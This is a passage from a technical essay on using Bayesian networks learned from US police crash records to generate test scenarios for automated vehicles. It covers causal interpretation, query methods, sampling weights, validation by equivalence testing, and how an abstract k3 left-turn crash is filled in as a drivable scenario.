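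Larger graphs follow the same rule, with an exception that bnlearn's *Score functions* describes. Reversing an arrow can change the score if it creates or removes a place where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. For example, if arrows ran from both traffic light and injury into crash type, the graph would imply that lights and injuries are unrelated among crashes as a whole, which the data could contradict.

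The data give no reason to prefer the published direction of the arrow from sequence type to traffic control over the reverse, which common sense suggests. According to the dissertation's list, sequence type has no parents and traffic control has no other parent, so reversing this arrow alone would change neither the score nor any probability that the network can calculate.

### Why an arrow is not a cause

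*Learning Bayesian Networks with the bnlearn R Package* (2009) points out that people often interpret learned networks as causal even when the data are purely observational. The published graph gives absurd results when read this way. The only arrow from weather goes to road surface, and no arrow leaves road surface. Rain would therefore make the road wet but have no effect on crashes or injuries. An arrow also runs from traffic control to type of intersection, so installing a traffic light could change the shape of the junction, but it would not affect which crashes happen there.

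Another difficulty is that the records contain only crashes. Suppose a million cars pass through a junction in dry weather and have 10 left-turn and 10 rear-end crashes. In rain, a million cars have 15 left-turn and 45 rear-end crashes. Rain has made left-turn crashes 50% more common, but their share of all crashes has fallen from a half to a quarter. A network built from the crash records would correctly show the smaller share, but someone who took this for the effect of rain on left-turn crashes would wrongly conclude that rain makes them less common.

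Even with data on every trip, looking at rainy trips is different from making it rain. Imagine a driving policy that makes 80% of its trips through a junction by day and 20% at night. It rains on 5% of the day trips and 20% of the night trips. The policy has a near miss on these shares of its trips:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 2% |
| Night | 4% | 8% |

Half of the rainy trips happen at night, so the near-miss rate on rainy trips is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8% = 5%. On dry trips it is about 1.5%, which makes rain look more than three times as dangerous. Suppose someone could make it rain on every trip without changing when the trips take place. The rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%, compared with 1.6% if every trip were dry. Rain itself therefore only doubles the risk, and the rest of the difference arises because rainy trips happen at night more often than dry ones.

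Statisticians write the probability of a near miss on rainy trips as P(near miss | rain), and the probability if someone made it rain as P(near miss | do(rain)). To calculate the second from a causal graph, they delete the arrows into rain, set rain to "yes" and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. This works only if the arrows represent causes and the graph includes the common causes that matter, such as time of day.

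### When testers need a causal graph

*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) argues that experts should draw such graphs, because methods based on association alone can produce false connections or miss the causes of dangerous situations. In its main example, low friction between tyres and road, an expert records how rain and temperature affect friction, and how friction affects the braking and steering a car needs to avoid a collision. Data then show whether the graph explains the danger well enough.

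Koopmann and colleagues want to use these graphs to design safety rules as well as to understand danger. A rule that always keeps a car five metres from others might lower the average risk in tests, but it doesn't help a car that slides on ice with nobody else nearby. It also makes the car keep an unnecessary distance from parked vehicles. A rule that addresses the cause, such as not driving in heavy precipitation and freezing temperatures, gives the developer reason to expect it to work in untested situations too.

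An expert's graph is weak because the expert's most important assumptions are the arrows left out. If the expert forgets that people drive more slowly in rain, the calculated effect of rain will be wrong, and crash records may not reveal the mistake. Song and colleagues defend their learned graph on related grounds. They argue that an arrow from traffic control to sequence type would require strong assumptions about how a sign or signal leads to a particular crash, and that the database has no variables to support those assumptions. They read the published arrow as informational, meaning that someone who knows the sequence type can say which traffic control was probably present.

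That defence is sufficient for drawing tests. A tester who wants to know where k3 crashes happen, or which crashes happen at traffic lights, needs only the joint distribution, whichever way the arrows point. But no query to the crash network can answer a developer's causal questions about why a policy failed or how to prevent the failure, such as whether rain makes the policy miss the turning car, or whether driving more slowly on a wet road would prevent the collision.

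A simulator can test the effect of rain because the tester controls the weather. Running the same k3 drive once dry and once in rain, with everything else unchanged, is the intervention do(rain), to the extent that the simulator reproduces wet roads and what a camera sees in rain. The tester still has to decide what to hold fixed. Human drivers may slow down in rain, so keeping the other car's speed the same tests the effect of rain on the policy alone, while letting that car slow down tests the effect on the whole encounter. An expert's causal graph helps because it shows which variables would change with the weather.

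### Why the network has no clock

The learned network treats a whole crash as one variable. A dynamic Bayesian network would instead repeat its variables at successive moments, with arrows from each moment to the next. One car's braking could then depend on where the other car was a second earlier, and the model could produce sequences of actions that don't appear in any crash report.

Song and colleagues chose the simpler network because it is easier to interpret and detailed enough to show which crashes and surroundings occur together. They also argued that the surroundings can be treated as fixed, since the vehicles' movements change much faster. Their most convincing reason is that the crash data do not support a finer model. The records include no times between events, and most strings contain only one event after the codes for the two drivers. Almost all of the timing in a dynamic network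 would have had to come from assumptions. Song and colleagues suggest such a network as a possible next step, along with finding more detailed records of how crashes unfold.

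## How does a conditional query yield a test distribution?

If a conditional query gives a setting a probability of 25%, a tester running 1,000 simulations uses that setting in 250 of them. The contents of the test suite therefore depend mainly on which variables the tester fixes.

### Exact answers

In the toy example with traffic lights and left turns, finding the share of left turns among crashes with injuries required multiplying table entries and adding the products for both kinds of traffic control. Variable elimination does the same in larger networks and gives exact answers. Suppose a tester fixes type k3, in which a car turns left out of a side street into the path of a car going straight, and asks for the traffic control and intersection type.

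Manner of collision is a parent of intersection type, but the tester has neither fixed it nor asked for it. The calculation therefore adds up the six manners of collision, written m:

P(control, intersection | k3) = P(control | k3) × Σₘ P(m | k3) × P(intersection | control, m)

Weather, injury and the remaining variables drop out of the formula because the probabilities of their values add up to 1. The formula needs only six products for each combination of control and intersection, whereas multiplying out every combination of the sixteen variables would take more than a trillion.

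In the published answer, 51% of k3 crashes involved a turning car that faced a sign and another car that faced neither a sign nor a signal. Of those crashes, 49.7% happened at four-legged intersections. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all k3 crashes that fit both descriptions, about 25%.

Scutari, who wrote the bnlearn software, warns in the lecture slides *Probabilistic Inference* that exact methods become impractical in networks with many variables and arrows. A network with sixteen variables and twenty arrows is small enough for exact methods, but Song and colleagues used bnlearn's own query functions, which work by simulation.

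### Answers by simulation

The simplest kind of simulation, logic sampling, treats the network as a machine for inventing crash records:

1. Draw a sequence type from the overall distribution.
2. Follow the arrows and draw a value for each further variable, using the row of its table that matches the values already drawn for its parents.
3. Keep the finished case if it meets the condition, and discard it otherwise.
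4. Repeat many times and count the kept cases in each category.

Song and colleagues ran each query 1,000 times and averaged the counts. They don't name the sampling method, but their results suggest logic sampling, which is the default according to bnlearn's *Perform conditional probability queries*. The query that fixed k3 and the query that fixed signals both averaged 128.2 k3 crashes at four-legged intersections with signals, as we'd expect if both counted matching cases among the same number of draws. The k3 counts add up to about 857, and k3 makes up about 4% of crashes, so each run must have drawn roughly 20,000 cases.

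Averaging removes most of the random variation between runs. For three-legged intersections with signals, the two queries give 15.7 and 15.5. However, more simulation can't make up for too few crash records. If a table is based on eight crashes, a million draws will still reproduce the peculiarities of those eight.

Logic sampling is wasteful when the condition is rare. Only 0.4% of the crashes in the data were fatal, so 20,000 draws yield about 80 fatal crashes, spread over 55 sequence types. Scutari gives an extreme example in which the condition holds once in a million cases. Logic sampling returned 0.333 after a million draws, while the correct answer was 0.25.

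bnlearn's *Approximate Monte Carlo inference* recommends likelihood weighting for such cases. This method sets the fixed variable to the required value in every draw and gives each draw a weight to correct for having done so. In Scutari's example it returned 0.249 after only 5,000 draws. For the fatal-crash query, the software would draw a sequence type from the overall distribution, set the injury to "fatal", and weight the draw by the probability that a crash of that type is fatal.

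A tester who turns these draws into simulations has to use the weights. Without them, the sequence types would appear as often as they do among all crashes, and fixing the injury would not affect which types are drawn. Allowing several values for one variable can also distort the mix, because the software then draws each value equally often. If a tester asked for the three types with a turn across another car's path, j1 would make up a third of the draws, although it accounts for only 8% of those crashes.

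### From outcome to sequence

To find out which crashes kill people, Song and colleagues fixed the worst injury at "fatal" and asked for the distribution of sequence types. These six were the most frequent:

| Type | What happens in a typical case | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| j2 | A car turning left hits an oncoming car that is going straight | 9.2% |
| j3 | A car going straight hits an oncoming car that is turning left across its path | 7.8% |
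| k3 | A car going straight hits a car that is turning left out of a side street | 3.9% |
| l7 | A car crossing the junction hits a car on the other road, which runs off to the right and hits a fixed object | 0.2% |
| l12 | A car going straight hits a car that crosses its path from the other road | 3.6% |
| l13 | A car crossing the junction hits a car going straight on the other road | 6.6% |

The paths of the two cars cross in all six types. The most common type, the rear-end crash d12, accounts for 17.1% of crashes but is not on the list. Type l7 is on the list although it is about eighty times rarer than d12, so it must be far more deadly.

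This is probably because l7 includes what happens after the collision, and a car that leaves the road and hits a tree or a wall was probably in a violent crash. But the most common strings of l7 and l13 are identical up to and including the collision between the cars. An automated vehicle that avoids this collision never reaches the events that distinguish l7 from l13, so a tester could merge the two types and use l7 as a reason to include high speeds.

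The fatal-crash query is based on only about 160 records, since 0.4% of the 39,850 crashes were fatal. That is fewer than three per sequence type on average. The six types are a reasonable guide to where to focus testing, but the order of the rarer types is unreliable.

In the learned graph, the worst injury is connected only to sequence type. Once the type is fixed, injury is independent of every other variable in the network, including speeding, speed limit and lighting. A query for fatal k3 crashes therefore returns the same distribution of conditions as a query for harmless ones, which is implausible for speed. A tester can use the network to find out which types are deadly, but would have to go back to the crash records to find out which conditions make a k3 crash deadly.

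### From sequence to surroundings

Song and colleagues fixed k3 and queried the network for the distribution of traffic control and intersection type. The three most common settings account for 62% of the total. In 25% of cases, the intersection has four legs and only the turning car faces a sign. Another 22% have the same control at a three-legged intersection, and 15% happen at four-legged intersections where both cars face a signal.

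Scutari also describes a query that returns only the single most probable combination. Here that would be the four-legged intersection with one sign, and a tester who used nothing else would miss three quarters of k3 crashes. The full distribution gives the following plan for 1,000 tests:

| Control for turning car / other car | Intersection | Average count | Tests in proportion | Tests with unknowns reassigned |
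|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign / none | Four-legged | 217.4 | 254 | 294 |
| Sign / none | Three-legged | 184.9 | 216 | 252 |
| Signal / signal | Four-legged | 128.2 | 150 | 177 |
| None / none | Three-legged | 45.9 | 54 | 69 |
| None / none | Four-legged | 40.5 | 47 | 60 |
| Sign / sign | Four-legged | 29.6 | 34 | 48 |
| None / sign | Four-legged | 20.0 | 23 | 27 |
| Signal / signal | Three-legged | 15.7 | 18 | 22 |
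| All other known settings | | 35.9 | 42 | 51 |
| Control or intersection unknown | | 138.7 | 162 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **856.8** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The count of unknowns relies on the column headings in Song's dissertation, which fit the rest of the data better than those in the preprint. A simulator can't build an unknown intersection, so the tester has to decide how to handle those 162 tests.

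The simplest solution is to drop the unknown cases and scale up the rest, which would give the top three settings 303, 257 and 179 tests. This assumes that the unknown cases resemble the known ones. But intersection type is unknown in 12.5% of the simulated k3 crashes and 21.8% of all crashes in the data, so the missing values are not spread evenly.

The last column of the table uses whatever is known about each case. For example, in 30.0 cases the turning car has a sign, the other car has none, and the type of intersection is unknown. Crashes with the same sign arrangement and a known intersection type occur at four-legged, three-legged and other intersections in the ratio 217.4 to 184.9 to 4.8. Dividing the 30.0 cases in the same ratio adds 16.0 to the first row and 13.6 to the second. NHTSA uses a more elaborate method, regression models, to estimate missing values for some variables in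 the crash database.

In this example, dropping the unknowns instead of reassigning them changes no row by more than nine tests. Discarding inconvenient records can have a much larger effect. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) started with 2,295 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, of which 1,911 had an unredacted narrative. It kept only those in which both parties were going straight or turning, because its simulator could easily reproduce these movements. The 235 remaining reports produced no tests of a vehicle backing up.

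Each test also needs values for the other conditions. In a second k3 query, 82% of the crashes happen in daytime, which corresponds to 821 of 1,000 tests. The car going straight was speeding in about 14 of 1,000 cases and the turning car in about 4. Drawing complete cases from the network is better than taking each condition from a separate query, because it keeps related conditions together, such as night and street lighting. The drawn cases still lack the speeds and distances that a simulator needs.

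Song and colleagues recommend running every scenario twice, with the system under test first as Vehicle 1 and then as Vehicle 2, so the 1,000 settings become 2,000 drives. Some conditions apply in only one role. For example, if the driving policy controls the car going straight, the tester can't make that car speed, because the policy chooses its own speed.

### From surroundings to sequence

The third query conditions on a feature of the location. A developer planning to run taxis in a district where nearly every intersection has signals might want to know which crashes happen there. Song and colleagues fixed the traffic control at "signal" for both cars and asked for the distribution of sequence types.

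The most frequent types in the published answer are i1, d12, j2 and j3. The first place of i1, in which a car drifts across its left lane line into a stopped oncoming car, is implausible for a type that makes up only 0.2% of all crashes. The ratios between the other types don't depend on that entry. For every 10 crashes of type k3, the numbers are:

| Type | All crashes | Four-legged intersections with signals |
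|---|---|---|
| k3, left turn out of a side street | 10 | 10 |
| d12, rear-end crash with a stopped car | 44 | 91 |
| j2, left turn, turning car hits oncoming car | 24 | 75 |
| j3, left turn, oncoming car hits turning car | 20 | 64 |
| l13, straight crossing paths | 17 | 35 |

k3 crashes are relatively rare at signals because most happen where the side street has only a sign. A suite for the taxi district would therefore contain more than seven j2 tests for each k3 test, while a suite drawn from all crashes would contain between two and three.

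### How the condition changes the suite

Bayes' rule explains these shifts. For any condition,

P(type | condition) = P(type) × P(condition | type) / P(condition).

A crash type's share of the test suite grows if the condition is more common among its crashes than among all crashes. Both cars faced signals in 49.1% of all crashes, but in only 19.5% of k3 crashes. Conditioning on signals therefore multiplies k3's share by 0.195 / 0.491, or about 0.4, reducing it from 3.9% to about 1.5%.

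When the condition is a fatal outcome, the multiplier measures how deadly a crash type is. Suppose 80% of the crashes in a district are rear-end crashes, of which 1 in 2,000 is fatal, and 20% are crossing crashes, of which 1 in 100 is fatal. Fatal crossing crashes then make up 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 of all crashes, and fatal rear-end crashes make up 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0004. Crossing crashes are therefore 0.002 / 0.0024, or 83%, of the fatal crashes. If the tester conditions on a fatal outcome in this district, about 833 of 1,000 tests would be crossing crashes, compared with about 200 if the tester conditions on the district alone.

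The choice of condition can change how good a driving policy looks. If a policy passes 99% of the rear-end tests and 80% of the crossing tests, it passes 95% of the suite for the district and 83% of the suite for fatal crashes. Both figures are correct, but they measure performance on different mixes of crashes.

*When and How Severely* (2026) found a similar difference between how easily learned driving models fail and how badly. Lane keeping needed a stricter operating limit than intersections or stop signals, but only 2.9% of its failures were highly severe, compared with 8.8% for intersections and 11.8% for stop signals. Choosing tests only by how easily the models failed would give lane keeping priority over situations in which failures are more serious.

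The right condition depends on the purpose of the test and can't be determined from crash data. A developer who wants to know how the taxis would handle the usual crashes of a district should condition on its roads, lighting and traffic control. Someone who wants to prevent deaths should condition on a fatal outcome, and an engineer who has just repaired a fault in left turns should condition on j2, j3 or k3.

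A tester can also combine conditions, such as fatal crashes and crashes at signals. For each type, the network multiplies three quantities: the type's overall share, its probability of being fatal, and its probability of happening at signals. This gives an answer even where the records contain few or no crashes that meet both conditions, because the calculation assumes that, within each type, crashes at signals are exactly as deadly as crashes elsewhere.

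## Does the queried distribution match the records?

Scenarios drawn from the network should contain roughly the same mix of crashes as the police records. Song and colleagues suggest validating their scenarios by running automated vehicles through them in simulation and seeing whether any fail. A failure would show that a scenario can expose a fault, but not that the scenario appears in the right proportion. The comparisons below, which Song and colleagues do not make, check the proportions using arithmetic on the tables in their preprint. The final version in *Accident Analysis and Prevention* may contain different numbers.

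### Too many crashes of type i1

The query for four-legged intersections with signals returns about 8,820 cases, of which 2,176 (25%) are type i1, in which a car drifts into a stopped oncoming car. But configuration I, which contains i1 and one other type, accounts for only 117 of the 39,850 recorded crashes (0.3%).

These figures conflict even if every i1 crash happened at such an intersection. Both cars faced signals in 49.1% of the records, and the intersection had four legs in 55.6%. These add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the records, about 1,870 crashes, must have both features. If a quarter of those were type i1, that type would have to make up at least 1.2% of all crashes, or about 460, which is four times as many as the whole configuration contains.

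The real gap is probably much larger. Type k3, the left turn out of a side street, makes up 3.9% of all crashes, and 15% of k3 crashes happen at four-legged intersections with signals, so k3 crashes at such intersections make up about 0.6% of all crashes. The query returns 17 times as many i1 crashes as k3 crashes, which would make i1 roughly 10% of all crashes. It also returns slightly more crashes of type i2, the other type in the configuration, than of k3, which would put i2 at about 0.6% of all crashes, twice the share of the whole configuration.

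Song's dissertation gives the same counts, and neither version explains them. Anyone with the original files could settle the matter by counting the i1 crashes at signals.

If a tester drew 1,000 tests from the published column, 247 would be i1 and 15 would be i2. Even if all 117 crashes in the configuration had happened at four-legged intersections with signals, the two types together should account for only about 10 tests. Leaving both out raises the share of every other type by 35%. The rear-end type d12 would rise from 133 tests to 180, and the left-turn type j2 from 109 to 147.

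### Speeding by day and by night

Song and colleagues report that the share of k3 crashes involving speeding is the same by day and by night. Their table gives 12.4 speeding cases out of 703.3 by day and 2.7 out of 153.3 by night, or 1.8% both times. The graph guarantees that these shares are equal, so their equality is not a finding about drivers.

Speeding has one parent, sequence type, and no arrow leaves it. Once a tester fixes the type, the network treats speeding as independent of every other variable:

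P(speeding, night | k3) = P(speeding | k3) × P(night | k3)

The network therefore has to give the same share of speeding by day, at night, in rain and on 25 mph streets, whatever the records contain. For example, 1,000 k3 crashes might include 800 by day and 200 at night, with drivers speeding in 8 of the day crashes (1%) and 10 of the night crashes (5%). A network without an arrow between speeding and time of day stores only the overall rate of 1.8% and would return it for both. A tester drawing 1,000 cases would then get, on average, 3.6 speeding crashes at night instead of 10.

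The speeding rate could differ fivefold between day and night in every sequence type without the learning algorithm adding an arrow from time of day to speeding. The arrow would double the number of rows in the speeding table from 55 to 110. With the seven values that Song and colleagues list for speeding, the new rows would need 330 more probabilities, and the Akaike score subtracts a point for each. In the invented example, separate rates for day and night improve the log-likelihood by about 5.6. If the same pattern held in all 39,850 crashes, the improvement would be about 225, which is less than the 330-point penalty.

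The records can't settle the question for k3 either, because the type has only about 1,550 of them, and at a rate of 1.8% only about 28 involve speeding. A tester who cares about speeding drivers at night should choose the number of such tests rather than rely on the network.

### Crossing crashes at T-junctions

The query for intersections with signals contains another set of equal numbers. For every 100 crashes of a type at four-legged intersections, it returns these numbers at three-legged ones:

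| Sequence types | Three-legged, per 100 four-legged |
|---|---|
| All twelve rear-end types | 19 |
| j2 and j3, left turn across an oncoming car's path | 12 |
| k3, left turn out of a side street | 12 |
| l12 and l13, straight crossing paths | 12 |
| f8 and f9, sideswipe while changing lane | 11 |

Intersection type has only two parents in the graph, traffic control and manner of collision. The query fixes the control, so the probabilities of each intersection type can vary only with the manner of collision. Presumably, nearly all rear-end types use the row for front-to-rear collisions, and most turning and crossing types use the row for angle collisions. The table therefore repeats a few ratios many times.

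The repeated ratio can hardly be right for straight crossing paths. At an ordinary T-junction, one road ends and drivers on it have to turn, so two cars from different roads can't both go straight. The records may include a few exceptions, such as a driveway opposite the side road or a coding mistake, but nothing suggests that the ratio of three-legged to four-legged crashes should be as high for straight crossing paths as for left turns. The query returns about 124 straight-crossing crashes at three-legged intersections with signals. They make up 13% of that column after removing i1 and i2, and a tester would have trouble building most of them in a simulator.

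An arrow from sequence type to intersection type would let the network learn the difference, but the intersection type table would grow from 306 free probabilities to 16,830. Replacing manner of collision as a parent with the ten crash configurations, which distinguish straight crossing paths from turns, would require only 17 × 10 × 3 = 510. A tester can also reject impossible combinations after drawing them, as long as the replacements keep the intended number of tests for each sequence type.

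### Records that count for more than one crash

The network very probably ignores the sampling weights and counts every record once. The table of configurations from Song and colleagues shows how much this matters for the mix of crashes:

| Configuration | Records | Crashes per record | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear end | 14,784 | 156 | 37.1% | 39.1% |
| Turn across path | 7,932 | 138 | 19.9% | 18.6% |
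| Straight crossing paths | 7,160 | 131 | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| Turn into path | 6,777 | 149 | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1,692 | 178 | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Head-on | 153 | 93 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Ignoring the weights would add about 20 straight-crossing tests to a suite of 1,000 and remove about 20 rear-end tests. This error is modest, but the error can be much larger for queries about injuries because NHTSA samples severe crashes more heavily.

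Suppose a region has 1,000 serious crashes, including 400 left turns, and 99,000 minor ones, including 19,800 left turns. An agency samples one serious crash in 10 and one minor crash in 100, so its files contain 40 serious and 198 minor left-turn crashes. Without weights, 17% of left-turn crashes appear to be serious, when the true figure is 2%. The sampling doesn't change the share of serious crashes that involve left turns, which is 40% in both the region and the files. The published query for the sequence types of fatal crashes is therefore fairly reliable without weights, as long as sampling depends mainly on severity, but a query for the chance that a k3 crash causes serious injury is unreliable.

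Weights also can't restore crashes that never entered the files. The *Supporting Statement for the Crash Report Sampling System (Part B)* defines the population as police-reported crashes on a trafficway, which excludes minor collisions that the drivers settled between themselves. Wu (2026) notes in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios* that low-severity crashes are much less likely to be reported systematically. If police learned of 90% of 1,000 crossing crashes but only half of 3,000 rear-end crashes, the rear-end share in the files would be 62.5% instead of 75%.

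### Unknown values and old records

Intersection type is unknown in 21.8% of the records, and the network treats "unknown" as another intersection type. Four-legged intersections account for 55.6% of all records. Their true share could be from 55.6%, if none of the unknown intersections had four legs, to 77.4%, if all of them did. Excluding the unknown records gives 71.1%.

Speed limits are unknown in 13.4% of the records, making "unknown" the third most common value, after 45 mph for both cars and 35 mph for both cars. The missing values also affect the urban or rural setting, because speed limit is its only parent in the learned graph. For those crashes, the network infers the setting from a missing entry.

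The records are also old. They cover 2016 to 2018, while NHTSA's current manual covers the years up to 2024. Wu cites studies showing that cars with automatic emergency braking have fewer crashes. The technology mainly addresses rear-end collisions. If it prevented a quarter of the rear-end crashes in the study and changed nothing else, their share would fall from 39% to about 32%. Every other type should then get more tests, even though those crashes had not become more frequent.

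### What a thousand repetitions can't reduce

Averaging each query over 1,000 runs reduces simulation error, the random variation that comes from drawing cases instead of calculating the answer exactly. In a single run, the number of k3 crashes at four-legged intersections with signals varies around 128 with a standard deviation of about √128, or 11. The standard deviation of the average over 1,000 runs is about 32 (√1,000) times smaller. The published 128.2 is therefore within about 0.7 of the average that unlimited runs would give, with 95% confidence.

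The records cover only some of the crashes that happened, so there is also sampling error. If the 1,550 k3 records were a simple random sample, this setting's 15% share would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. On the scale of the published counts, that is 15 cases either way, about twenty times the simulation error. Repeating the query doesn't reduce the sampling error, because every run uses the same tables.

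The margin is wider still for fatal crashes, because the data contain about 160 of them. If 16 of those were of one sequence type, its share would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 16%. In a suite of 1,000 tests, the right number for that type could be anywhere from about 60 to 160.

Even these margins are probably too narrow. NHTSA (2022) describes the database as a multi-stage survey. The agency first selects areas and police forces and then individual reports, so many crashes in the sample share the same roads, weather and reporting habits. The sample therefore provides less information about the country than the same number of crashes drawn independently from all over it.

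In *bnlearn cpquery*, a reply to a user whose query results kept changing, Scutari recommends more draws for rare conditions and says that a small network can generate ten million in a few seconds. The extra draws make the results stable to several decimal places, which can be mistaken for precise knowledge of real crashes.

### Refitting and checking the network

The most direct repair is to use the sampling weights when filling the tables:

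P(control | type) = total weight of crashes with this type and control / total weight of crashes with this type

The weights need rescaling before the algorithm uses them to choose arrows. A record stands for about 148 crashes on average, so with the raw weights the software would treat the data as 5.9 million independent records. Every improvement in fit would be multiplied by about 148, while the penalty stayed the same. The arrow between time of day and speeding, which has a penalty of 330 points, would then need an improvement of only 2.2 points in the unweighted data. Chance could easily produce that, so the graph would fill with meaningless arrows. Dividing all the weights by their average avoids this because they then add up to the actual number of records.

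To check whether the network's answers are right, which refitting doesn't show, a tester can fit it to four fifths of the records and compare its answers with counts in the remaining fifth, about 7,970 crashes. This would have exposed the error in the i1 result. At least 375 of the held-out crashes should have happened at four-legged intersections with signals. The query implies that at least 92 of those were i1, but the whole of configuration I would contribute only about 23 crashes. It is best to hold out whole sampling areas so that crashes from the same police force don't end up on both sides of the comparison.

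A tester can measure sampling error with the bootstrap, which means relearning the network from many resampled data sets, repeating the query each time, and checking how much the answers vary. Here too, it is better to resample whole areas. The sequence types should also be found again for each data set, because the grouping depends on the sample. But every resampled data set has the same faults as the original. If police missed half of the minor rear-end crashes, the share of these crashes will be too low in every relearned network.

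### How close is close enough?

Counts from held-out records will never match the network's distribution exactly, so the tester needs a rule for how large a difference to accept. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it only tests for evidence of a difference. With few records it may miss a large difference, and with many it will detect differences too small to matter.

Equivalence testing starts from the largest difference the tester will accept. *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation* (Wu, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian version for crash scenarios. The tester first chooses the features that matter for the system under test and sets a tolerated range of differences for each, called the region of practical equivalence. A statistical model then estimates an interval that contains the difference with 95%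 probability. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the two data sets count as equivalent on that feature.

Wu and colleagues tried this on rear-end crashes. One data set had 5,000 synthetic crashes from *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024), meant to represent crashes in the United States. The other had 866 reconstructed crashes from Germany, all with injuries, so Wu and colleagues reweighted the American set to resemble injury crashes.

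The comparison covers four features: the lead car's change in speed during the crash, how hard each of the two cars braked, and the point of no return, after which even full braking by the car behind can't prevent the collision. A gap is the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves, so a gap of 0.05 means the shares below any chosen value differ by at most five percentage points. A ratio compares how common a kind of crash is in the German and American sets.

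| Feature | Statistic | 95% interval | Tolerated region | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car's change in speed | Difference in means, m/s | −0.11 to 0.27 | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| | Gap | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.05 | No |
| | Ratio, changes of 15 km/h or more | 0.91 to 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.05 | No |
| Point of no return | Gap | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.10 | Yes |
| | Ratio, at least 1 second before impact | 0.68 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.10 | No |
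| Lead car's braking | Gap | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.15 | Yes |
| | Ratio, no braking | 0.81 to 1.02 | 0.80 to 1.20 | Yes |
| Following car's braking | Gap | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0 to 0.15 | No |
| | Ratio, no braking | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 1.20 | No |

Only the lead car's braking passed the equivalence test on every statistic, although the paper refers to the following car instead in one sentence. Wu and colleagues concluded that the data sets were not practically equivalent. Ordinary significance tests gave nearly the opposite results, with no significant difference in the lead car's change in speed, which had failed the equivalence test, and a clear difference in its braking, which had passed.

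The failures are limited evidence of a mismatch. Every interval that failed still overlaps its tolerated region, so the data are compatible with both an acceptable difference and one that is too large. The regions were also only illustrative, and Wu and colleagues made those for the change in speed strict to show how the two kinds of test can disagree.

The choice of feature to compare matters as much as the tolerance. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) used a non-Bayesian equivalence test to compare ratings of generated scenes and real videos. The test allowed a difference of half a point on a five-point scale, and the generated scenes passed easily. This supports the claim that the scenes look real to people, but it doesn't show that dangerous encounters occur among them as often as on the road, which a test distribution has to get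 right.

Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested each feature separately and ignored correlations. Testing the crash network this way would miss errors caused by absent arrows. The network can have the right share of speeding crashes and the right share of night crashes but a badly wrong share of crashes that involve speeding at night. A tester should therefore check combinations of features, especially those the graph assumes are independent.

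Such checks need many records. Suppose 15% of k3 crashes occur at four-legged intersections with signals, and a tester accepts an error of two percentage points in that share. A held-out fifth of the data contains about 310 k3 crashes. Even if exactly 15% of them occurred at these intersections, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 19%, which is wider than the accepted range of 13% to 17%. A simple random sample would need about 1,200 k3 crashes, and a survey like this one would need somewhat more.

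The files for 2019 to 2024 should contain about 3,100 k3 crashes if the yearly numbers have stayed the same. If the old network failed to match them, either the network was wrong from the start or American crashes have changed. To find out which, the tester could refit the same graph to half of the new records and compare the result with the other half. A good match would suggest that the crashes have changed, while another mismatch would suggest that the graph is wrong.

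## How does an abstract scenario become a drive that can be simulated?

A draw from the network is a list of categories, but a simulator needs numbers. Suppose the network returns type k3, in which Vehicle 1 turns left out of a side street and Vehicle 2, going straight on the main road, hits it. The draw also specifies a four-legged junction with a sign for Vehicle 1 only, daylight, clear weather, a dry road, a 35 mph limit on both roads and no speeding. It does not specify speeds, distances, the exact shape of the junction, anything that blocks a driver's view, or how each driver reacts to the other. Song and colleagues call adding the cars' movements "an important next step" and leave both this and validation in simulation to future work.

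### Filling in a k3 crash

The table below completes the scenario. Only its first four rows come from the network.

| Detail | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Crash type | k3 | Network |
| Junction | Four legs, sign for Vehicle 1 only | Network |
| Conditions | Day, clear, dry | Network |
| Speed limit | 35 mph on both roads | Network |
| Vehicle 2's approach | From Vehicle 1's left | Crash code, read as Vehicle 1 turning to head the opposite way |
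| Lane width | 12 feet | NHTSA's draft left-turn test |
| View | Clear | Assumption |
| Vehicle 2's speed | 35 mph (15.6 m/s), constant | Assumption that it drives at the limit |
| Vehicle 1's start | At rest at the stop line | Assumption that the sign is a stop sign and the driver obeyed it |
| Vehicle 1's acceleration | 2 m/s² | Assumption |
| Vehicle 1's path to the meeting point | 9 m | Tester's drawing of the junction |
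| Vehicle 2's distance when Vehicle 1 starts | 47 m | Calculation |

The last value, Vehicle 2's starting distance, must make both cars reach the meeting point together. Accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², Vehicle 1 covers 9 m in √(2 × 9 / 2) = 3 seconds, and Vehicle 2 travels 15.6 × 3 ≈ 47 m in that time. If Vehicle 1 accelerated at 3 m/s² instead, it would need only 2.4 seconds, and Vehicle 2 would have to start 38 m away. Both versions fit the same draw, but the second gives Vehicle 2 less time to react. A tester should therefore run the scenario over a range of accelerations.

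### The tested car in each role

A k3 scenario tests two abilities when the tested system takes each role in turn, as Song and colleagues recommend. Waymo had already put its system into both roles in reconstructed fatal crashes.

As Vehicle 2, the tested car has the right of way and must respond to Vehicle 1's mistake. If it can brake at 7 m/s², it needs 17.5 m to stop from 35 mph. It can therefore travel another 29 m before braking after Vehicle 1 starts to move, so the policy has 1.9 seconds to begin braking and still stop before the meeting point. If Vehicle 1 accelerates at 3 m/s², the policy has 1.3 seconds. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², it has 1.0 second even in the original version.

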